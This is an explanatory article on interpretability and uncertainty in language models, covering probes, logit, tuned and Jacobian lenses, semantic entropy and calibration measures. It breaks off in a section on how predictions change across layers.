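# Do language models hold several candidate answers and hidden uncertainty?

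## What would it mean for a model to hold several answers or to be uncertain inside?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word comes next. Anyone who has the model's files can stop the calculation behind an estimate partway and inspect the numbers computed so far, called intermediate states. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what these states encode and how the network computes with them. Researchers in uncertainty quantification look for a measure of how far a user should trust each answer, since a model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Both groups have reason to ask whether the intermediate states also contain other answers the model might have given, or some sign that its final answer is wrong.

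A remark like "the model was torn between two cities" could refer to several different facts about a network, one of which is true of every network. Telling them apart requires knowing a little about how a model produces a single word.

### From a question to a word

Suppose a model is asked "In which city was X born?", where X is a minor historical figure. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at the question mark can come to include information about X. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately.

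Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here the hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that it is the only channel between layers in a standard model. If a late layer uses an alternative answer that an early layer computed, that answer must have travelled through the residual stream, at this position or an earlier one.

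After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that each city name is a single token, that Lyon, Geneva and Turin get logits of 5.0, 4.3 and 3.2, and that all other tokens score low enough to ignore. (All the numbers about X are invented.) The three probabilities are then 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

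A decoding rule outside the network then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here Lyon. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about six runs in ten give Lyon, three Geneva and one Turin. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network repeats the calculation for the next one. Since the draw happens after the network has finished, ten runs can name three different cities even if their hidden states were identical before the draw.

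In a trivial sense, then, every model represents several answers to every question. The last hidden state determines the entire output distribution, so it must somehow encode Geneva's probability of 0.30. The softmax also never returns exactly zero, so even a model that has thoroughly memorised X's birthplace gives a small probability to every other city. Finding Geneva in the last hidden state therefore adds nothing to what we already know from the output probabilities.

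### Four stronger claims

The claims worth testing go beyond this, and each calls for its own evidence.

One claim is that the hidden states at intermediate layers already contain candidate answers, which are possible answers that a researcher can read from a state whether or not the model goes on to give them. A state that encodes several candidates at once holds a superposition of answers. (Interpretability researchers also use "superposition" for something different, the packing of many features into few dimensions.) The claim is substantial because the intermediate layers need not encode any cities. They might encode only X's nationality and century, with the city worked out near the end. Testing the claim requires a reading method, such as a lens, which turns an intermediate state into token probabilities, and a control showing that the method did not supply the candidates itself.

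A further claim is that the model uses the candidates in its later computation. Geneva might be readable from the state at layer 20 but have no effect on later layers. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to remove or strengthen Geneva's trace in that state, run the remaining layers, and find a change in the output that an arbitrary edit of the same size does not produce.

Another claim is that the model has a signal, separate from its output probabilities, that tracks how likely its answer is to be right. The 0.60 on Lyon is already a signal of sorts. Imagine two questions on which the model's output probabilities are the same 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but the leading answer is correct in one case and wrong in the other. A separate signal would tend to differ between them. The architecture allows for such a signal. Liang and colleagues describe the model's computation as a chain in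 which the hidden state determines the token probabilities and these determine the probabilities of different meanings, with information lost at each link. For instance, the final normalisation discards the length of the hidden vector, so two states that differ only in length give identical probabilities. Researchers can test whether the lost information is useful by checking whether a score computed from hidden states predicts correctness on new questions better than the output probabilities do.

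The last claim is that the model can report this signal. If a user asks how sure it is, a model will produce text such as "about 60 percent", which is its verbal confidence. The model generates this text in further forward passes, which may use the signal or may only reproduce what people tend to write about obscure birthplaces. Researchers could support the claim by showing that the stated figure follows the signal from question to question and changes when they alter the signal.

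A model can use candidate answers only if it holds them, and it can report an internal state only if it has that state. The claims are otherwise independent. For example, a model could hold one candidate and a strong signal that it is wrong, or five candidates and no signal of which to trust.

### Reading a state and changing it

Much of the evidence about hidden states comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to predict some property, here usually whether the model's answer is right. The model's weights don't change while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the property is decodable from the hidden states.

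*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what probing does and does not establish. One worry is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's states. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with control tasks, in which they replaced the real labels with random ones that a probe could only memorise. Flexible probes often scored well on both the real and control tasks, while linear probes showed a wider gap between them. A deeper worry is that the model may not use the information a probe finds in its states. The researcher trains the model and the probe separately, for different tasks, and does not check whether the model's later layers use the same information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover the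 property from the models' states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "leftover" for information from earlier processing that a state can still encode even though no later step uses it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening, which means changing the hidden state during the computation and observing the output. In amnesic probing, which Belinkov also describes, Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions those probes relied on, and repeated the process. High probe accuracy beforehand did not reliably mean a large loss in the model's word prediction afterwards. By contrast, when Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier nudged hidden states along the gradient of a probe for subject–verb agreement, the model got better at agreement. So a probe sometimes finds information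 the model uses, but an intervention is needed to determine whether it has.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false statements incorrectly, then applied an existing linear probe for truth to the hidden state just before the answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, to rank 16,384 directions in two ways: by how heavily the probe weights them, and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Twelve directions were in the top hundred of both rankings. Deleting 16 directions that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements, and deleting 54 flipped it on 27 percent. Deleting directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent,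 though it shifted the probe's output much more, and deleting random directions flipped 1 percent. The gap between shared and probe-only directions was smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2 percent against 8.5, and nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" without making the answers more accurate. The results still support the modest conclusion that a direction's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

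A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, swapping the states of tokens in the middle layers flipped the prediction, though a probe recovered little from them. In the final layer, a probe read the count easily from image tokens, but swapping their states no longer affected the prediction. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores something. Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough edit will break the model and change its output regardless of what information the edit removed. This is why the Gemma experiment included random deletions and checked that the model still produced a valid "True" or "False".

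### Where uncertainty comes from

A hidden state can contain several candidate answers without the model being uncertain. Suppose a researcher asks a model about a person, X, and finds Lyon and Geneva encoded with equal strength. The model may lack the information to choose between them. There may be two people called X, one from each city. Or the question may have been "Name a city where X lived", and both answers are correct.

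Uncertainty from missing knowledge is traditionally called epistemic, and uncertainty inherent in the task or data is called aleatoric. More training data could in principle reduce only the epistemic part. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down. Their example, restated here with a coin, is a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two: the coin always lands heads, or it always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under definitions that measure disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero under definitions that count them. An ambiguous question is also a standard example of irreducible uncertainty, yet a system that can ask the user what they meant can reduce it. In practice, naming the source of the uncertainty is safer than relying on the two terms.

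The source of uncertainty strongly affects common uncertainty scores. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 triplets of questions. Each triplet had one version with a single correct answer, one that accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one with needed context removed. They ran 16 scoring methods on five models and measured how well each score picked out the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Verbal confidence scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions and 0.26 on those with several valid answers. At least for scores based on probability, part of the reason is that a model that spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers gives each only 1/N, so the score wrongly indicates a gap in knowledge. The questions with missing context had the opposite effect.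 The models almost never asked for clarification; they settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The experiment left out models that reason at length before answering, which may behave differently.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) argues that even variation in a model's answers is an unreliable sign that a question is ambiguous. "When did the series The Office end?" has one answer for the British series and another for the American, but a model that has learned only the American date may give it under both readings, so its answers don't reveal the ambiguity. A model can also give different answers to two rewordings of a clear question. The paper proposes having the model list the possible readings of a question and measuring the spread over those readings, without generating any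 answers.

### Wordings and meanings

A model can spread probability over different wordings of the same answer without being uncertain about the answer itself. For example, it may divide its probability between "Lyon" and "X was born in Lyon" while being quite certain of the city. The next-token distribution can also hide uncertainty. If the answer opens with "X was born in", each of those tokens may have a probability near 1 even though the model is still very uncertain about the city.

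Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. It measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. The procedure samples a number of answers to a question $x$, puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, and adds up the probabilities within each cluster $c$. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution:

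$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If a model gives Lyon a probability of 0.60, Geneva 0.30 and Turin 0.10, semantic entropy and ordinary entropy are both 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If the sentence "X was born in Lyon" replaces Geneva, still at 0.30, ordinary entropy stays at 0.90 but semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because the two Lyon answers have the same meaning and a combined probability of 0.90.

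The clustering step depends on judgement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters, and so registered uncertainty about a launch date that the model had right. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a false birthplace from its training data will name the same wrong city every time, so its semantic entropy will be zero. If hidden states carry a separate signal of correctness, it would be most useful for detecting these consistent errors.

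### Calibration and ranking

Confidence, understood as an estimated probability that an answer is right, can be checked over many answers against the fraction that are right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and that fraction, so nine in ten answers given at 0.9 confidence should be correct. Uncertainty in the sense of spread has no correct value to check it against.

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. It is zero when the two match in every group. Say a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and since the groups are the same size, ECE is 0.1.

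AUROC instead measures the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of the same twenty answers, 13 are right and 7 are wrong, which makes 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs, and 45 are ties, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91, or about 0.55. These confidences are off by only 0.1 on average but barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. Detecting ambiguous questions appears to be harder. The method of Nahum and colleagues reached 0.63, and methods that compare answers reached 0.61.

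A confidence score can also rank answers perfectly and be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.99 and 0.98, and two wrong ones with 0.97 and 0.96. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But average confidence is 0.975 and accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.475 with all four answers in one group. If the model had given all four a confidence of 0.5, ECE would be 0 and AUROC would be 0.5.

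Whether poor ranking or poor calibration matters more depends on the use. Good ranking is enough for someone who wants to send the least trustworthy tenth of a model's answers to a human reviewer, but someone who reads "90 percent" and acts on it needs calibration. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because with enough labelled answers one can map each score to the accuracy observed at that level without changing the order. If every answer has the same score, no remapping can produce a ranking. More of the published evidence concerns ranking. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty methods, of which 146 tested whether a score predicts correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures.

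## How are predictions read from the middle of a model, and how can the reading mislead?

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has labelled in advance. Seeing which cities a model might name before it names one requires a readout that covers the whole vocabulary. The model already contains such a readout, the unembedding matrix, but training fitted that matrix to the hidden states of the last layer. A lens applies the matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, and the three best-known lenses differ in how they compensate for the layers they skip.

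Write $\Delta_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, and $L$ for the last layer. Because layers only add, one can express the model's output distribution through the state at any earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta_k\Big)\Big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Someone who stops the computation at layer $\ell$ does not have the sum. Each lens makes do with a fixed map, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that are the same for every prompt:

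$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

### Three maps to the last layer

The simplest choice is to change nothing, setting $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The results made sense on GPT-2. For example, the early guesses after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive", and over the layers the readouts gradually approached the final distribution.

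The post also explains why it is mildly surprising that the logit lens gives sensible readouts. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, and the lens would then return nonsense. Training makes this less likely because each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and because a penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even on GPT-2, the lens missed some information. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readout until the very last layers. The model must have encoded the word somewhere to copy it.

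Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, replaced both fixed choices with learned ones. If the later layers add something far from zero on average, leaving it out hands the unembedding an unfamiliar kind of vector, and $b_\ell$ can supply the missing average. If the layers use different coordinates, $A_\ell$ can translate between them. The tuned lens learns a separate pair for each layer by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens readout:

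$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The model's weights stay fixed. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next word, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. Learning such facts is a known risk with ordinary probes.

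A toy example with invented numbers shows what a correction map does. In it, a hidden state consists of two numbers and there is no normalisation. The unembedding uses the first number as the score for Lyon and the second as the score for Geneva, and it always scores Turin 0. After layer 20 the state is (1, 3), and the remaining layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens gives scores of 1, 3 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.11 for Lyon, 0.84 for Geneva and 0.04 for Turin. A lens whose correction matrix swaps the numbers gets (3, 1), which gives Lyon 0.84 and Geneva 0.11, the same as the model's final output. The state after layer 20 already encoded Lyon as the top answer, but in coordinates that the unembedding does not use.

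Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic took a different route to the matrix in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does not learn to imitate outputs. It measures what a small change to the state does to the rest of the computation. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is a table of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final state at position $t'$ per unit of a tiny change in the $j$-th number of the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Attention passes information forward, so a change at $t$ can affect the output at that position and at every later one. The lens averages over all of them:

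$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. Averaging is meant to keep what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say and to remove effects specific to one context. The J-lens uses $A_\ell = J_\ell$ and $b_\ell = 0$. In the toy case, $J_\ell$ is exactly the swap.

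Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the reference code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their statistics are atypical. Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for each number in the hidden state. Each reading then takes a single matrix multiplication. The size of the corpus seems to matter little, since in Gurnee and colleagues' tests a lens fitted on ten prompts already beat the other two lenses.

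### What the tuned lens repaired

By 2023 the logit lens had failed on several families of models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, the team averaged the readouts over many texts and compared them with the model's average final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages diverged by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family, diverged by 0.0068 bits.

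The tuned lens reduced the bias substantially. It also had lower perplexity at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is choosing between, so lower is better. The tuned lens's perplexity fell from layer to layer, which fits the idea that the network gradually refines a guess.

A lens can predict a model's output well using information the model itself doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that affect the tuned lens also affect the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens readout most. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden state and ran the remaining layers. The effects on the lens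 and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens readout and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways, more so at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

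This partly answers the objection that a probe may rely on information the model does not use. However, the test started from directions that the lens relies on, so it could not find information that the model uses but the lens does not. It also concerned directions that matter across many texts, so a high score for Geneva on one prompt could still have no effect on the answer.

### Imitating the output can hide the steps before it

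The tuned lens can also hide intermediate steps, as a comparison with the J-lens showed. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the colour of a planet that the prompt described without naming. In successively higher layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments in the first 58 percent of the network's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower, if it appeared at all. Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, it learns to use any early sign of that output and ranks it above the intermediate step.

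The same pattern held on six sets of prompts that each required an unspoken intermediate concept. On all six, the J-lens recovered the concept most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably, and on two the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. The order reversed when the lenses were scored on agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Which lens is better therefore depends on what is being measured. A tuned-lens readout estimates the token the model is about to produce, whereas a J-lens readout lists words that the state tends to promote, now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading its distribution as a prediction of the next token. For example, a J-lens value of 0.3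 for Geneva does not mean there is a 30 percent chance that the model will say Geneva.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the J-lens readout as an expectation over the model's anticipated future readouts, which it breaks down into predictions over a short horizon and a sparse set of concepts. These future readouts are therefore mostly ones that come soon.

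The lenses also give different directions for editing a state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the logit and tuned lenses as tools for reading a state that are largely useless for changing it. Experiments on Gemma-3-4B by Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, suggest instead that the logit lens is better suited to changing the model's output and the J-lens to changing what the model reasons from. To make the model output a chosen word, they added that word's direction to the state at the last token. The logit lens direction worked for at least 90 percent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, but the J-lens direction needed layers 22 to 30. To change what the model reasoned from, they swapped one country for another at the country's own token and checked whether the answer became the new country's capital. The J-lens directions succeeded for 73 percent of pairs at their best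 layer, compared with 2 percent for the logit lens directions at the same layer.

### A broad readout need not mean a doubtful model

Suppose a tuned lens at layer 20 gives Lyon and Geneva a probability of 0.5 each. The model may be undecided, but the way the lens was trained allows another explanation.

Consider all the prompts whose states at layer 20 look the same to the lens. It has to give them all the same readout. The readout that minimises the average KL divergence is the average of the model's final distributions on those prompts, $\bar p$, and its entropy splits into two parts:

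$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty in the model's final outputs. The second is how much those outputs vary between prompts in ways the lens cannot predict. For example, a model might end with 0.95 on Lyon and 0.05 on Geneva for half the prompts, and the reverse for the other half. Each final distribution has an entropy of 0.20 (in natural logarithms). The lens does best by giving each city 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. The extra 0.49 arises because the lens cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The readout would be the same if the model ended with 0.5 on each city for every prompt.

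A lens can fail to tell prompts apart even when the model has the information to do so, because the lens reads only one position. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma-3-4B. When a prompt asked for the capital of Russia, they replaced the hidden state at the word "Russia" with the corresponding state from a prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the model still answered Moscow, because the information about Russia had already reached later tokens. Before that information reaches the last token, the state there may not yet encode which country the question is about. A tuned lens reading that state would spread its probability over many capitals, even if the model's answer is never in doubt. The information may also be at the position the lens reads, but in a form that no affine map can extract.

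The second term in the formula is the loss that training a tuned lens minimises, so anyone who fits one can measure it. If the loss at a layer is large compared with the entropy of the readouts, most of that entropy may come from the lens. This split is approximate because a real tuned lens only approximates the ideal readout. Even when the loss is small, the state may encode two competing cities or only something that predicts an uncertain ending, and telling these apart requires an intervention.

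A narrow or plausible readout can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the bias term $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A sensible-looking early prediction may therefore reflect what usually comes next in text and carry little information about the prompt.

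A lens that imitates the model's output well can still give different probabilities from the model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested models on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes for which the correct next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens had been trained only to match the model's final output, but its readouts from intermediate layers were closer to the correct probabilities than that output was. Someone who took the readouts as the model's confidence would have overestimated the accuracy of the model's final probabilities.

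Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens also makes its predictions shift in a predictable direction as they approach the last layer, which a rational belief should not do. The sequence of predictions is therefore a poor record of a belief changing with evidence. This bias is weaker in the tuned lens, but *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between wrong answers and the tuned lens's commitment layer, the layer from which the top token stays the same.

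### Limits of the Jacobian lens

All three lenses score single tokens, so their readouts can misrepresent the number of candidate answers. If the vocabulary splits both Geneva and Genoa after "Gen", the readout before the answer can show only "Gen", and a model with both cities as candidates might appear to have one. One answer may also appear as several entries. Gurnee and colleagues report that the concept of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a model's input, appears as separate entries, "prompt" and "injection". They propose an extension to longer phrases but expect that others can improve on it. They also call the readout a bag of concepts, since it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the three are related. If it contains two cities, they could be rival answers or, say, a birthplace and a place of death. Similarly, the neighbouring numbers,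 such as 39 and 41, that appeared beside "forty" when the model was counting characters may not have been rival answers.

Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how often this happens or why. Most readouts from roughly the first third of the network are noise. The researchers left open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on another model, Minerva-7B, and found that the two disagreed mainly in the first third of the network. The disagreement does not show which lens is right, and both may be wrong.

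Later work suggests that the lens itself causes at least part of the problem. Researchers changed the backward pass that computes the Jacobians so that errors build up less as it moves down through the layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens produced "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the original did so only at layer 14. The smallest models they tested showed no such gain. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which also modifies the backward pass. It then computes a separate average Jacobian for each of eight clusters of similar states and combines them with weights chosen to bring out known intermediate steps. Fitting therefore requires labelled examples, so the lens could favour the kinds of step its designers thought to include.

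Averaging is a more basic weakness. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the average of many Jacobians can be far from every one of them. Suppose the toy state is (1, 3), and the later layers swap the two numbers in half of all contexts and leave them alone in the other half. The average map then turns (1, 3) into (2, 2), and the lens creates an apparent tie by giving Lyon and Geneva 0.47 each. In every actual context, the model gives one city 0.84 and the other 0.11.

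Averaging can also hide a word that the model is using. In Zahedi and colleagues' tests with antonyms and English–French translation, the J-lens at layer 4 ranked a word only about 200th at the word's own position, and swaps along J-lens directions almost never worked. But copying in the whole state from a prompt with a different word changed the answer 80 to 88 percent of the time, so the state did contain the information and the model used it. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, while country names ranked first or second at their own position from layer 1. The researchers think that averaging over contexts preserves the effects a word has consistently, which suits names better than words like "flat". Questions about cities and people may therefore be among the easier cases for this lens, and its success on them may not carry over to other kinds of answer.

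### GPT-2 and the outside reviewers

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The comparison used 60 held-out prompts and was based on how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were nearly tied, with ranks of 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the J-lens.

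That result conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. They had also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next token, and GPT-2 is the model on which the logit lens was first shown to work. The replication's second measure is harder to dismiss. It scored both lenses on the tokens one to five places ahead, where a lens that averages over later positions should do well, and the J-lens lost at every distance. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its ranks in the early layers about twentyfold, but it still lost at every layer. Neither measure tested the lens's main purpose, which is to recover unspoken intermediate steps, and the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters. The replication is good evidence that the J-lens predicts text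 poorly in small models, but weak evidence about what it reveals in large ones.

The same experiments showed that any lens can score well without reading anything from the state if it always ranks common tokens highly, because those tokens are often the right prediction. When the replication kept only the largest one percent of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens began to win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top choice on all 60 prompts was one of the same nine generic filler tokens, such as commas. Part of the tendency to favor common tokens comes from a constant that the final layer adds to each token's score, which had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A candidate answer is therefore stronger evidence about the state if it ranks higher than it does on unrelated prompts.

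Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed Anthropic's paper. Nanda's group reproduced some of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to fit the J-lens. Nanda found the evidence that models store intermediate results convincing, especially the experiments in which changing an unspoken intermediate result changed the answer. But Nanda considered the lens a useful but crude approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that are not there. Nanda also noted that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain came from including later positions. On this view, the J-lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

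## Does the path through the layers look different when the model is unsure?

Reading a hidden state with a lens after every layer gives a sequence of predictions, often called a trajectory. For the question about X's birthplace, the leading candidate might be "the" at layer 5, Geneva at layer 18, and Lyon from layer 24 to the end, which makes layer 24 the commitment layer. If the trajectory shows how the model settles on an answer, we would expect an unsure model to switch candidates more often and settle later. One run of the model would then be enough to detect uncertainty, without sampling several answers or training a probe.

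### From common words to specific ones

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026, first posted October 2025) used the tuned lens to follow the leading candidate through the layers of four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80 percent of these early common tokens, and nearly all of the rare tokens that led after the first layer. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

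"Guess" may be too strong a word for the early layers' top prediction, since a tuned lens tends to predict common tokens when a state contains little information about the next token. Gupta and colleagues checked whether training had biased the lens towards "the". They retrained it with that token's weight in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This makes a training artefact less likely, but it doesn't show that the model uses "the" as a provisional answer. The early state may just contain little information about the answer yet, in which case a shift from "the" to "Lyon" doesn't mean the model replaced one answer with another.

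The evidence is firmer for a later stage, because it includes an intervention. On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the valid labels (A to D, say) rising to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model choosing between them in the second half. To test this without a lens, the researchers copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question, where the allowed answers were "positive" and "negative", into a run on an exam question with lettered options. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it at a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In the second half, the top-ranked letter kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On sentiment questions, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Some of the apparent wavering may therefore reflect a default preference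 for certain labels.

The layer at which a token first becomes the top prediction also depends on the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, this typically happened around layer 5 for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token name, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A detector that treated a late layer as a sign of uncertainty would therefore flag the "New" in "New York City" even when the model reliably gets the city right.

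### Second place settles after first

The leading token often stops changing well before the last layer. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the remaining layers do. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and recorded the layer at which each of the top five places in the ranking settled on its final token. They kept only cases where first place had settled within the first 85 percent of the layers. On average, the places settled in order, from first to fifth. The tendency was moderate, with about 59 percent of pairs of places settling in the expected order (a score of 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1 that counts ties as failures).

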